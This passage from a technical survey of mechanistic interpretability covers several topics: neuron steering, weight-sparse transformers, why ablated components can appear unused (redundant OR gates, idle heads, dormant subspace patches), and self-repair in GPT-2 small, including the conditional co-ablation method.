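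The table compares 16 neurons, which is within this range, with the other counts. It also includes Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary and John task as an example with heads.

| Study | Unit | Number | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Attention head | 26 | 144 | 18% |
| De Cao and colleagues | LSTM hidden unit | 5 | 1,300 | 0.4% |
| Arora and colleagues | MLP neuron at one position | about 200 | about 2.3 million | 0.009% |
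| Ernst and colleagues | Coordinate of a head's output | 16 | 147,456 | 0.01% |

The last two shares measure different things. Arora and colleagues removed the information from all the other MLP neurons and checked that the behaviour survived, while Ernst and colleagues left the whole model running and added a signal. A share also depends on the total number of units counted. Each head in Qwen3-8B has 128 of these coordinates, so if the 16 neurons were in 16 different heads, they would involve 1.4% of the model's 1,152 heads.

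Steering the model through so few neurons doesn't show that its own computation uses only a few neurons. In the translation task, the added signal probably switches the model to translating, and the rest of the model still has to compute which French word to output.

The signal can also be much stronger than anything the model normally produces. Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 without worked examples and 0.5 with them, so that $a'$ is 0.3. A scale factor of 4 would add 1.2 and take the neuron far outside its usual range. Changing a few neurons this much could then have the same effect as many smaller changes in an ordinary run.

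Another reason for caution is that the coordinates of a head's output, unlike MLP activations, don't form a privileged basis, because no nonlinear function acts on them separately before the head writes to the residual stream. The model's computation is therefore probably not organised around these coordinates, even though a few of them are enough to steer it.

In a separate experiment, Ernst and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B's writing towards 150 concepts, using a set of 256 neurons for each. There were 81 neurons that each appeared in more than 80% of the sets, which suggests that some of the chosen neurons are general control points. Other neurons seemed to reflect the content, because related concepts tended to share more neurons.

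A researcher could test whether the model normally relies on the selected neurons by ablating them while giving it the worked examples. If accuracy stayed high, the model would have another way to identify the task. To test whether the model uses little besides the selected neurons, the researcher would have to ablate the other neurons instead, as in any test of faithfulness.

### Training models with sparse weights

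Another approach is to train a model whose computation is easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small transformers that predict Python code. In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. Gao and colleagues forced most weights to zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections and discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

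After each ordinary training step, the procedure for training sparse-weight models kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It started with a dense model and gradually lowered the number of weights kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. A zeroed weight could return if a later training step made it large enough. The procedure also limited activations, so that about a quarter were nonzero at each point where the limit applied.

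They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Each unit is a single MLP neuron, a single coordinate inside an attention head, or a single connection point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. They learned a mask to select which units to keep, as Bhaskar and colleagues did for edges. The mask keeps or removes a unit at every token position at once, so a neuron counts once no matter how many tokens it acts on.

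For each task, Gao and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss, usually 0.15, or roughly an 86% probability on the right answer. They fixed all other units at their average over the training data. This is demanding because an average over general Python code doesn't preserve what the task's prompts have in common. They found that patching between matched prompts gave better scores but less satisfying circuits. In one task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the name.

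At the same loss on a task, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Removing a task's circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on that task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the quotation mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. This is about as close as any study has come to fully explaining a language model's behaviour, although the task is extremely simple.

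In a task about closing nested lists, the circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. This suggested that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how Gao and colleagues measure circuit size. They count the connections, or nonzero weights, between a circuit's units, but they remove whole units rather than individual connections. If ten neurons in a dense model read from the same ten coordinates of the residual stream, all 100 connections are counted, even if most of them hardly matter. In a sparse model, most of those weights would already be zero.

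The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because current chips process dense blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, whereas GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. They consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable dense ones. However, widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller, so wider sparse models may still bring further gains.

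These results show that a transformer can do some simple tasks with very small circuits if its training encourages them. They also show that dense models of similar ability need larger circuits, measured in the models' own neurons and weights. A dense model might use the same algorithm in superposition, or it might use a different one. The shared mistake on long lists favours the first possibility for that task, but two different algorithms could fail on the same input.

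To connect the two kinds of model more directly, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate each model's activations into the other's. In the sparse model, they changed a coordinate that represents the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, choosing between a colon and a new line. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. Because the experiment is a form of steering, it shows that the dense model responds to the translated signal, but not that its own circuit is equally small.

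## Deciding whether a component with no effect is unused

Whichever units a study counts, most of them usually score close to zero. Such a score from one kind of patch on one set of prompts can have at least six causes, and in most of these cases the unit may still be important for the task.

| Cause of the zero | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The activation is the same on both prompts. | Subtract one saved activation from the other. If the difference is near zero, choose prompts that change it. |
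| The activation differs, but nothing reads the difference. | Check whether the patch changes any later component, and try other values, including large ones. |
| Another component carries the same signal. | Denoise the component alone, or noise both components together. |
| The component's effects cancel out. | Look at each prompt, and each route through the model, separately. |
| The component works only on other inputs. | Repeat the experiment with other tasks and kinds of text. |
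| The measure or the gradient misses the effect. | Patch directly instead of estimating, and compare the model's full output distributions. |

The experimenter has already saved both activations, so the first test needs no further runs and is worth doing for every component that scores zero.

A component's effects can cancel across prompts. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of whichever name comes first in the sentence. If the right answer comes first in half the prompts, ablating the head lowers the logit difference by 2 on that half and raises it by 2 on the other half. The average effect is 0, but the average absolute effect is 2.

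A component's effects can also cancel within a single prompt, when its direct effect on the output and its effect through later components have opposite signs. Path patching can measure the two effects separately.

A coarse measure can hide an effect too. If ablating a head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1 on every prompt, accuracy stays at 100%.

### A toy model with four components

Several of these causes can occur in the same model. Take one with components A, B, C and D and the output

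$$y = \max(A, B) + D$$

$y$ does not depend on C. On the clean prompt, all four components equal 1, so $y$ is 2. On the corrupted prompt, A, B and C equal 0 and D still equals 1, so $y$ is 1.

| Experiment | $y$ before | $y$ after | Components exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise any one component | 2 | 2 | None |
| Denoise A or B | 1 | 2 | A and B |
| Denoise C or D | 1 | 1 | None |
| Noise A and B together | 2 | 1 | A and B, as a pair |
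| Patch D into the clean run from a third prompt, where D = 0 | 2 | 1 | D |

Someone who noised the components only one at a time would conclude that the model needs none of the four, although three of them affect its output. A and B score zero because each duplicates the other. D scores zero because its value is the same on both prompts. C has no effect in any of the experiments.

We know that C is unused only because we can read the formula. With a language model, a researcher would know only that C had no effect in the experiments so far, and D also had no effect until the third prompt.

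### Combinations that work like logic gates

Heimersheim and Nanda compare a pair like A and B, where either one is enough, to an OR gate in electronics. A pair whose members are both necessary is like an AND gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently.

They built all three in a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. For the AND and OR gates, each working head contributes 1 and each ablated head contributes 0. If $x$ is the sum, the outputs are

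$$\text{AND} = \max(0,\, x-1) \qquad \text{OR} = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$$

| Heads working | $x$ | AND output | OR output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The OR output is flat around $x = 2$, so its gradient there is zero and attribution patching gives both heads a score of zero. The AND gate has the same problem in denoising experiments, which start from $x = 0$.

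Chen and colleagues ran three search methods with noising on the OR gate. ACDC and Edge Pruning each kept one head, and attribution patching kept neither.

Searches for small, faithful circuits tend to leave out duplicates. Chen and colleagues argue that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness includes every input to each AND and ADDER gate, but only one input to each OR gate. So the model may well use an edge that a faithful circuit leaves out.

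To recover the missing edges in GPT-2 small, they searched once with noising and once with denoising, and compared the two circuits:

- An edge that appears only in the noising circuit belongs to an AND gate.
- An edge that appears only in the denoising circuit belongs to an OR gate.
- An edge that appears in both belongs to an ADDER gate.

They checked these labels on the Mary and John task by removing either one or two edges into the same component, and the results fit all three labels. For AND edges, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR edges, removing one did very little. For ADDER edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

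The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two circuits equal in size. This reduced mislabelling to an acceptable level by their own measure, but equal size is a convention, and some edges may still be mislabelled.

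They then tested circuits from a combined search on three tasks: the Mary and John sentence, the date range, and sentences such as "Many girls insulted", which should end with "themselves". The circuits had between 100 and 5,000 edges. Removing a combined circuit damaged the model more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, as expected if noising had missed some OR edges. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, except with attribution patching, where the combined circuits were clearly more faithful.

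Combined circuits also varied less when Chen and colleagues repeated the search with different random seeds. For example, among the 1,000-edge circuits that Edge Pruning found for the Mary and John task, pairs from noising alone differed in about 90 more edges, on average, than pairs from the combined search. This fits the idea that noising picks arbitrarily among the inputs to an OR gate.

In the Mary and John circuit, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always come from heads with the same role. For instance, several induction heads feed the same S-inhibition head, and any one of them may be enough. AND gates usually combine inputs from heads with different roles. For example, the induction heads need input from both the duplicate-token heads and the previous-token heads.

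It is unclear how common each gate is. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while the other two methods found far fewer OR edges. The proportions probably depend more on the search method than on GPT-2 small.

Noising and denoising single units can still miss parts that matter. Suppose a model has two parallel mechanisms with two necessary parts each, and either mechanism is enough:

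$$y = \max(\min(A, B),\ \min(E, F))$$

All four parts equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising A changes nothing because E and F still work, and denoising A changes nothing because B is still corrupted. The same is true of the other three parts, so every part scores zero in both directions. The only way to detect their effects is to patch two parts at once, such as by denoising A and B together.

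### Heads that are idle on some inputs

Some heads score zero because they write almost nothing. A head's attention weights have to sum to 1, so it must attend somewhere even if no earlier token is relevant. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, and the vector they copy from it is often close to zero.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 scores for spotting idle heads in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, they scored every head, set the outputs of all heads with scores beyond a threshold to zero at once, and recorded the model's answer.

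Earlier studies had used one of the 12 scores, which measures attention to the first token. When heads were chosen by this score, an average of 4.6% could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. With the best of the other 11 scores for each model, the average was 12.2%, ranging from 5.8% to 20.6% between models. The most reliable score was the average size of a head's output divided by the average for its layer. Attention patterns alone are a poor guide to whether a head is unused, because a head can attend mostly to the first token and still produce output that the model's accuracy depends on.

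This experiment removes all the selected heads together, so it is stronger evidence than a sweep that removes one head at a time. But Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected the heads anew for each question, and a head that the model can do without on one question may be essential on another. The result therefore doesn't show that the same 12% of heads could be deleted permanently. MMLU accuracy is also a coarse measure, since it records only whether the model picks the right option.

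They also selected heads separately on two other benchmarks. For each layer, the output-size score flagged a similar share of heads on all three benchmarks. This is reassuring about the score, but it doesn't show that the same heads were idle each time.

A head's importance can vary with the text. Guo and colleagues (2024), as described by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, found that the effect of zeroing an individual head in Llama-2-7B could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub.

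*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tests whether such heads would work if they received the right input. In the task, each line of the prompt has three words. The first two are arbitrary, and the third repeats either the first (the ABA rule) or the second (the ABB rule). The model has to complete the last line by following the rule in the earlier ones.

A prompt with no earlier lines doesn't show which rule applies, and Gemma-2-2B followed ABA on only 1% of such prompts. Wessel then patched in the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads from prompts with ten example lines, which raised accuracy to 56%. Given the same prompt, the model repeated the first or second word depending on which rule the ten examples had followed. Patching random heads left accuracy below 1%.

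Nine of the 16 heads retrieve the answer, and the other seven carry the rule. Patching only the nine retrieval heads raised accuracy to just 18%, so patching all 16 did more than copy in a finished answer.

Accuracy on prompts without examples was only 1%, so ablating the retrieval heads could hardly lower it or show whether they worked. Wessel therefore added a vector that represents the rule to the residual stream, which raised accuracy to 86%. Zeroing the nine retrieval heads then reduced it to 13%. She multiplied the vector by 25, which moved the model far from its normal state, but a random vector of the same size left accuracy at 0.5%. So the retrieval heads are dormant on prompts without examples, meaning that they have little effect but still work when a rule is supplied.

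### Information that is present but unread

Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that property, but not that any later component uses it.

In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied this gap in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They generated 28 dialogues in which two speakers plan a research project. Each speaker has one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, but never states it. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the position where the model is about to write a speaker's next message.

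At layer 8, a probe identified the other speaker's level with 79% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. By layer 40, accuracy was close to chance. To see where the information has an effect, Okamoto and Sarti took pairs of dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise and patched the stream vector from one into the other. They measured how far this moved the output of a probe at the last layer towards the level in the dialogue the vector came from. The effect was 1% at layer 8, 86% at layer 36, and above 90% from layer 40 onwards.

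The effect had to approach 100% near the last layer, as in any sweep over the residual stream at the last position. But the set-up did not require it to reach 86% as early as layer 36, or to be close to zero at layer 8.

Later layers may still read the early information despite the zero effect at layer 8. The other speaker's messages are still in the prompt, so later layers can collect the same information again from those earlier positions and outweigh the patch. The effect would then be zero because the information is duplicated across positions.

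The probe at the last layer is also a weak measure, because the speaker's level can hardly be decoded that late in the model. But a check that doesn't use a probe supports the finding. Patching at layer 8 left the model's five most likely next tokens almost unchanged, while patching in later layers replaced about one in three. Okamoto and Sarti tested only one model, on dialogues written by a version of the same model, and they call the study an initial demonstration.

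The weights alone can sometimes prove that the model doesn't use a piece of information. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so the neurons' activations can vary in at least 2,304 independent directions without changing the block's output. This holds for every input and every combination of removals, because the activations affect the rest of the model only through that output.

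### Switching on a dormant path

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a component with work that it doesn't normally do. This can happen when they patch along a single direction in a component's activations instead of replacing all of them. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the chosen direction, the patched activation is

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{old}} + \big(v \cdot (a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}})\big)\, v$$

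*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a subspace activation patch can combine two directions that contribute nothing in an ordinary run. Activations vary along the *disconnected* direction, but this variation doesn't affect the output. The *dormant* direction could change the output, but the activations don't vary along it.

Their example is a small network that copies its input. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers and then computes the output from them:

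$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

Here $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant, and $h_3$ carries the signal. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5.

| Patch | Hidden numbers after the patch | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Replace $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Replace $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Replace $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
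| Replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$ and not at all in $h_2$, so patching along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ adds 2 to each. This raises $h_2$ from 0, its value in every ordinary run, to 2, which adds 4 to the output. The result is the same as replacing $h_3$, even though replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely has no effect.

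Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small, using pairs of Mary and John prompts that differ in which name comes first. They used gradient descent to find a direction, at the last token in layer 8, along which patching would make the model behave as if the names were in the other order. They did this once for the MLP block's neurons and once for the residual stream. In the table, a fall of 100% means the model has no preference between the names on average.

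| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP block's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

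Removing the part of the MLP direction that does not affect the block's output eliminated most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and further experiments supported the view that it does carry information about name order.

Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of one weight matrix, the kind of edit that ROME makes. An edit to a fact could therefore succeed by the same mechanism, activating a dormant path in a layer that never stored the fact. This would help explain why Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing poorly predicts where edits work.

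In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the direction-learning method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because $h_3$, the direction everyone agrees is right, would also fail it.

The direction of $h_3$, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 if that part keeps its reduced length. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it to length 1 would weaken the effect further, but with the patching formula above, rescaling brings the output back to 5. Rescaling does the same for the misleading direction, so the test does not separate the two directions in this network with or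 without rescaling.

They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2 small. The model itself completes 91.6% of the sentences correctly, so they consider a patch that switches 4.2% of answers a null result. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that consistently halves the logit difference matters even if it rarely switches the answer on its own.

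The deeper disagreement is about what an explanation should describe. According to Wu and colleagues, activations nearly always vary partly in directions that the next step ignores, so a direction that mixes read and unread parts is a normal feature of the network's geometry. One can also describe the toy network as making three copies of $x$, two whose effects cancel and a third that reaches the output. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent but find it implausible for real models, because nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would have to contain such a cancelling pair.

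*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of patching along a learned direction with the effect of replacing the full activation at the same place. For the MLP, the direction has the larger effect, 46.7% against −8%, which suggests a dormant path. But the direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than the whole stream, 140.7% against 123.6%, so a larger effect doesn't prove that a path is dormant. The paper also points out that patching along a direction never moves the activation further than replacing it completely would, so checking the size of the change won't reveal a dormant path.

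Both sides' measurements help decide whether the MLP block is unused. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results, with 4% of answers switched for the MLP block and 70% for the residual stream. Replacing all the neurons shows that the block contributes little to the difference between these prompts. Patching the learned direction shows that it could contribute more if its activations moved in an unusual way. The block is probably dormant for this purpose, and it would be wrong to report 46.7% as its share of the model's normal computation.

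### Removing parts in any combination

The strictest standard is that researchers can remove a set of parts in any combination without changing the output. Parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split a model's weights into simpler parts, is based on this requirement. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of parts $P_k$ and looks for parts of which each input needs only a few. To test the unneeded ones, it scales each part by a factor $m_k$:

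$$W' = \sum_k m_k P_k, \qquad 0 \le m_k \le 1$$

The factors for the necessary parts stay at 1. The output should then remain nearly the same whatever values the other factors take.

Weaker tests can wrongly classify parts as unused. Removing parts one at a time misses duplicates, like A and B in the model $y = \max(A, B) + D$, because the remaining copy keeps the output the same. Removing the whole set at once detects duplicates but misses parts that cancel. If one part adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, although removing either one alone changes the output.

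For that model, it is easy to check every combination on the clean prompt. With each component, the other three can be present or removed in eight ways:

| Component | Cases in which removing it changes $y$ |
|---|---|
| A | 4 of 8 (whenever B is missing) |
| B | 4 of 8 (whenever A is missing) |
| C | 0 of 8 |
| D | 8 of 8 |

A researcher can safely remove any combination of A and C, or any combination of B and C, but not all three. So A and B can't both count as unnecessary under this standard, though it doesn't determine which to keep.

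A real model has too many combinations of heads to check them all, so researchers have to sample. Suppose each trial removes each head with probability one half. A trial then has a 1 in 4 chance of removing both members of a duplicate pair, and 20 trials would miss the pair only 0.3% of the time. But if ten heads carry the same signal, the chance of removing all ten is 1 in 1,024 per trial, and 20 trials would miss the group 98% of the time. One extra trial that removes all the heads being tested would catch the group.

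Even a complete check covers only the inputs and replacement values that the researcher tried. If the formula for $y$ also included the term $\max(0, C-1)$, every experiment on the model would give the same result as before, because this term is zero when C is 0 or 1. But if a prompt raised C to 3, the term would add 2 to the output. This limit doesn't apply when the researcher can prove from the weights that a part can't matter, as with the unread directions in an MLP block.

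A claim that heads are unused should state the prompts tested, the values that replaced the heads' outputs, the combinations of heads ablated, the measure used and the smallest effect the experiment could detect. For example, a study might report that zeroing 40 heads singly, all together and in 200 random subsets never changed the logit difference by more than 0.05 on 500 Mary and John prompts. That result would not rule out the same heads being essential for another task, such as translating French.

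## Measuring how other components compensate for a removed one

Ablation measures what a model loses without a component, which can be much less than the component normally contributes. In the best-known example, Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads of GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Part of the behaviour survives because the contributions of later components change, an effect researchers call self-repair.

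Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the same three heads and found a larger loss, a drop of 0.28 (11%) from a logit difference of 2.57. The two studies differed in at least two ways. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and 15 sentence templates, with the right name either first or second, while Gong and colleagues set the outputs to zero and used one template, with the right name always first. Unlike mean ablation, zeroing also removes the constant part of a head's output, which could explain the larger loss, but neither study varied these choices one at a time. In both studies, about nine tenths of the behaviour remained.

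### The backup heads

With the name movers gone, Wang and colleagues measured again how strongly each remaining head acts on the output. Heads that had helped only slightly were now the main contributors. They kept the eight with effects above 2% that had no other role in the circuit, and called them backup name movers. They describe this choice as arbitrary, and the eight heads are a mixed group:

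| Heads | Behaviour in the intact model |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend to the right name and copy it, like name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to both names and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the wrong name and copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and lowers its score |

Two of these heads, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0, so removing the name movers can't change the two heads' outputs. Their effect on the logits can change only because later parts of the model process those outputs differently.

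### Direct and total effects

To measure self-repair, researchers compare two quantities. A component's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the logits through the residual stream. Its *total effect* is the change in the logits when they ablate the component and let everything after it recompute. If no later component depended on it, ablation would change the logits by exactly the direct effect it removes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore define

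$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is replaced by one with no direct effect, and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The same calculation works for the logit difference. Gong and colleagues report the direct effects of all the heads before and after removing the name movers. The row for everything else comes from subtraction.

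| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

Self-repair is −0.28 + 2.52 = 2.24, or 89% of what the name movers contributed. Only about half comes from the eight backup heads. The rest comes from other heads, which together went from opposing the right answer to supporting it slightly. These other heads include the two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10. Wang and colleagues had already found that these two oppose the right answer less after the removal, and that 10.7 starts to support it.

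Compensation also shows up when several heads are removed together. Removing the eight backup heads alone lowered the logit difference by 0.30, about as much as removing the three name movers. Removing all eleven lowered it by 1.30, although the effects of removing each one separately add up to only 0.67. Even then, about half of the original logit difference remained, so the list of heads that can do this job is probably incomplete.

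### Self-repair outside the Mary and John task

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes self-repair. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which could teach a model to cope without any one of them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. When they removed whole attention layers while a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla recalled facts, other layers compensated, as did late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top prediction.

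*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains part of the effect in GPT-2 small. Head 10.7 lowers the score of a token that earlier layers are already predicting, if that token appears earlier in the text. In the Mary and John sentence, the name movers raise the score of "Mary" and 10.7 lowers it. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so 10.7 lowers its score less. The head is doing the same thing as before with a different input, although the result looks like compensation.

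Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text instead of a chosen task. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B and other small models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied enormously between tokens. On some tokens later components did not compensate at all, and on others they overcorrected, so the model did better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects, but its direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the change in the logit after ablation. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

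**Normalisation** accounts for some of it without any component reacting. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

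$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect on it is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation produces perhaps 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

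The replacement value also affects this. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of tokens when the replacement came from other text, 99% with the mean, and 100% with zero. Zeroing another head could raise the right token's logit even where that head had been helping. In the Mary and John task, however, normalisation explains little of what the backup heads do. When Gong and colleagues held the scale at its intact value, 81% of the growth in the backup heads' effects remained.

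Rushing and Nanda also traced some self-repair to what they call **anti-erasure**. Certain MLP neurons erase part of an earlier head's output. When the head is removed, they erase less, which makes up for some of the loss. A few neurons account for most of this effect on any one prompt, but they differ from prompt to prompt.

Even when self-repair varies this much, ablation can still rank components correctly if their direct effects differ enough. Suppose three heads have direct effects of 2, 0.2 and 0.02, and self-repair offsets between 50% and 85% of each. Ablation then measures an effect of 0.3 to 1 for the first head, 0.03 to 0.1 for the second and at most 0.01 for the third, so the ranking stays the same. If the direct effects were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the same amount of self-repair could put the heads in any order. Ablation can therefore still find the main parts of a circuit when importance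 is heavy-tailed, with a few heads far above the rest, even if it badly understates their effects. A heavy-tailed distribution doesn't help with finding backup components, whose effects in the intact model may be close to zero.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues look for such heads by measuring each one twice, before and after removing a known part of the circuit. The researcher supplies the set of heads to remove, here the three name movers. For each remaining head $u$, the method, called conditional co-ablation, works as follows:

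1. Run the intact model and save its logits, $z_0$.
2. Ablate $u$ alone and save the logits, $z_u$.
3. Ablate the name movers $S$ and save the logits, $z_S$.
4. Ablate the name movers and $u$ together and save the logits, $z_{S,u}$.
5. Score the head by how much the size of its effect has grown:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(z_S - z_{S,u}) - E(z_0 - z_u)$$

The size of a change $v$ in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities $p_t$ and averaged over prompts:

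$$E(v) = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t\, v_t$$

This ignores any change that shifts all logits by the same amount, and gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer to the prompt. Steps 1 and 3 are the same for every head and only need to be run once, so scoring the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small takes 284 evaluations of the prompt set.

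Subtracting the first effect gives a score of zero to any head that matters equally before and after the removal, however large its effect, because such a head isn't a backup.

Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring heads one at a time in the intact model can't always find a backup. Let $q$ be 1 if the name movers are working and 0 if not, and let $b$ and $n$ be the activations of two other heads, both equal to 1. Suppose the score of "Mary" is

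$$y = q + (1-q)\,b$$

This is an OR gate between $q$ and $b$. The activation $n$ does not appear in it, so that head is irrelevant.

| Measurement | Backup $b$ | Irrelevant head $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of $y$ in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Change in $y$ from ablating it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Change in $y$ from ablating it after the name movers | −1 | 0 |

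Any score calculated from the first three rows gives both heads the same value. Only the last row separates them.

The proof covers scores built from those three measurements, and other information from the intact model can still help identify backups. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output correlates with that of the name movers, and this ranking found the backups almost as well as their own method. Ranking heads by how much they attend to the right name did slightly better, but it requires knowing what a name mover does.

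The method was tested on how well it ranks Wang and colleagues' eight backup heads above the other 133 heads. This is measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method in the intact model | 0.665 |
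| Effect of ablating each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Attention to the right name | 0.96 |

The best attribution method was Kramár and colleagues' version of attribution patching, which blocks the gradient through one layer at a time. Taking the difference between its attributions before and after the removal raised its score from 0.665 to 0.938. Comparing the two states therefore matters much more than exactly how an effect is measured.

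The list has an AUC of 0.941 but still contains mistakes at the top, where a researcher would look. Four of the top eight heads were documented backups, as were about six of the top 20.

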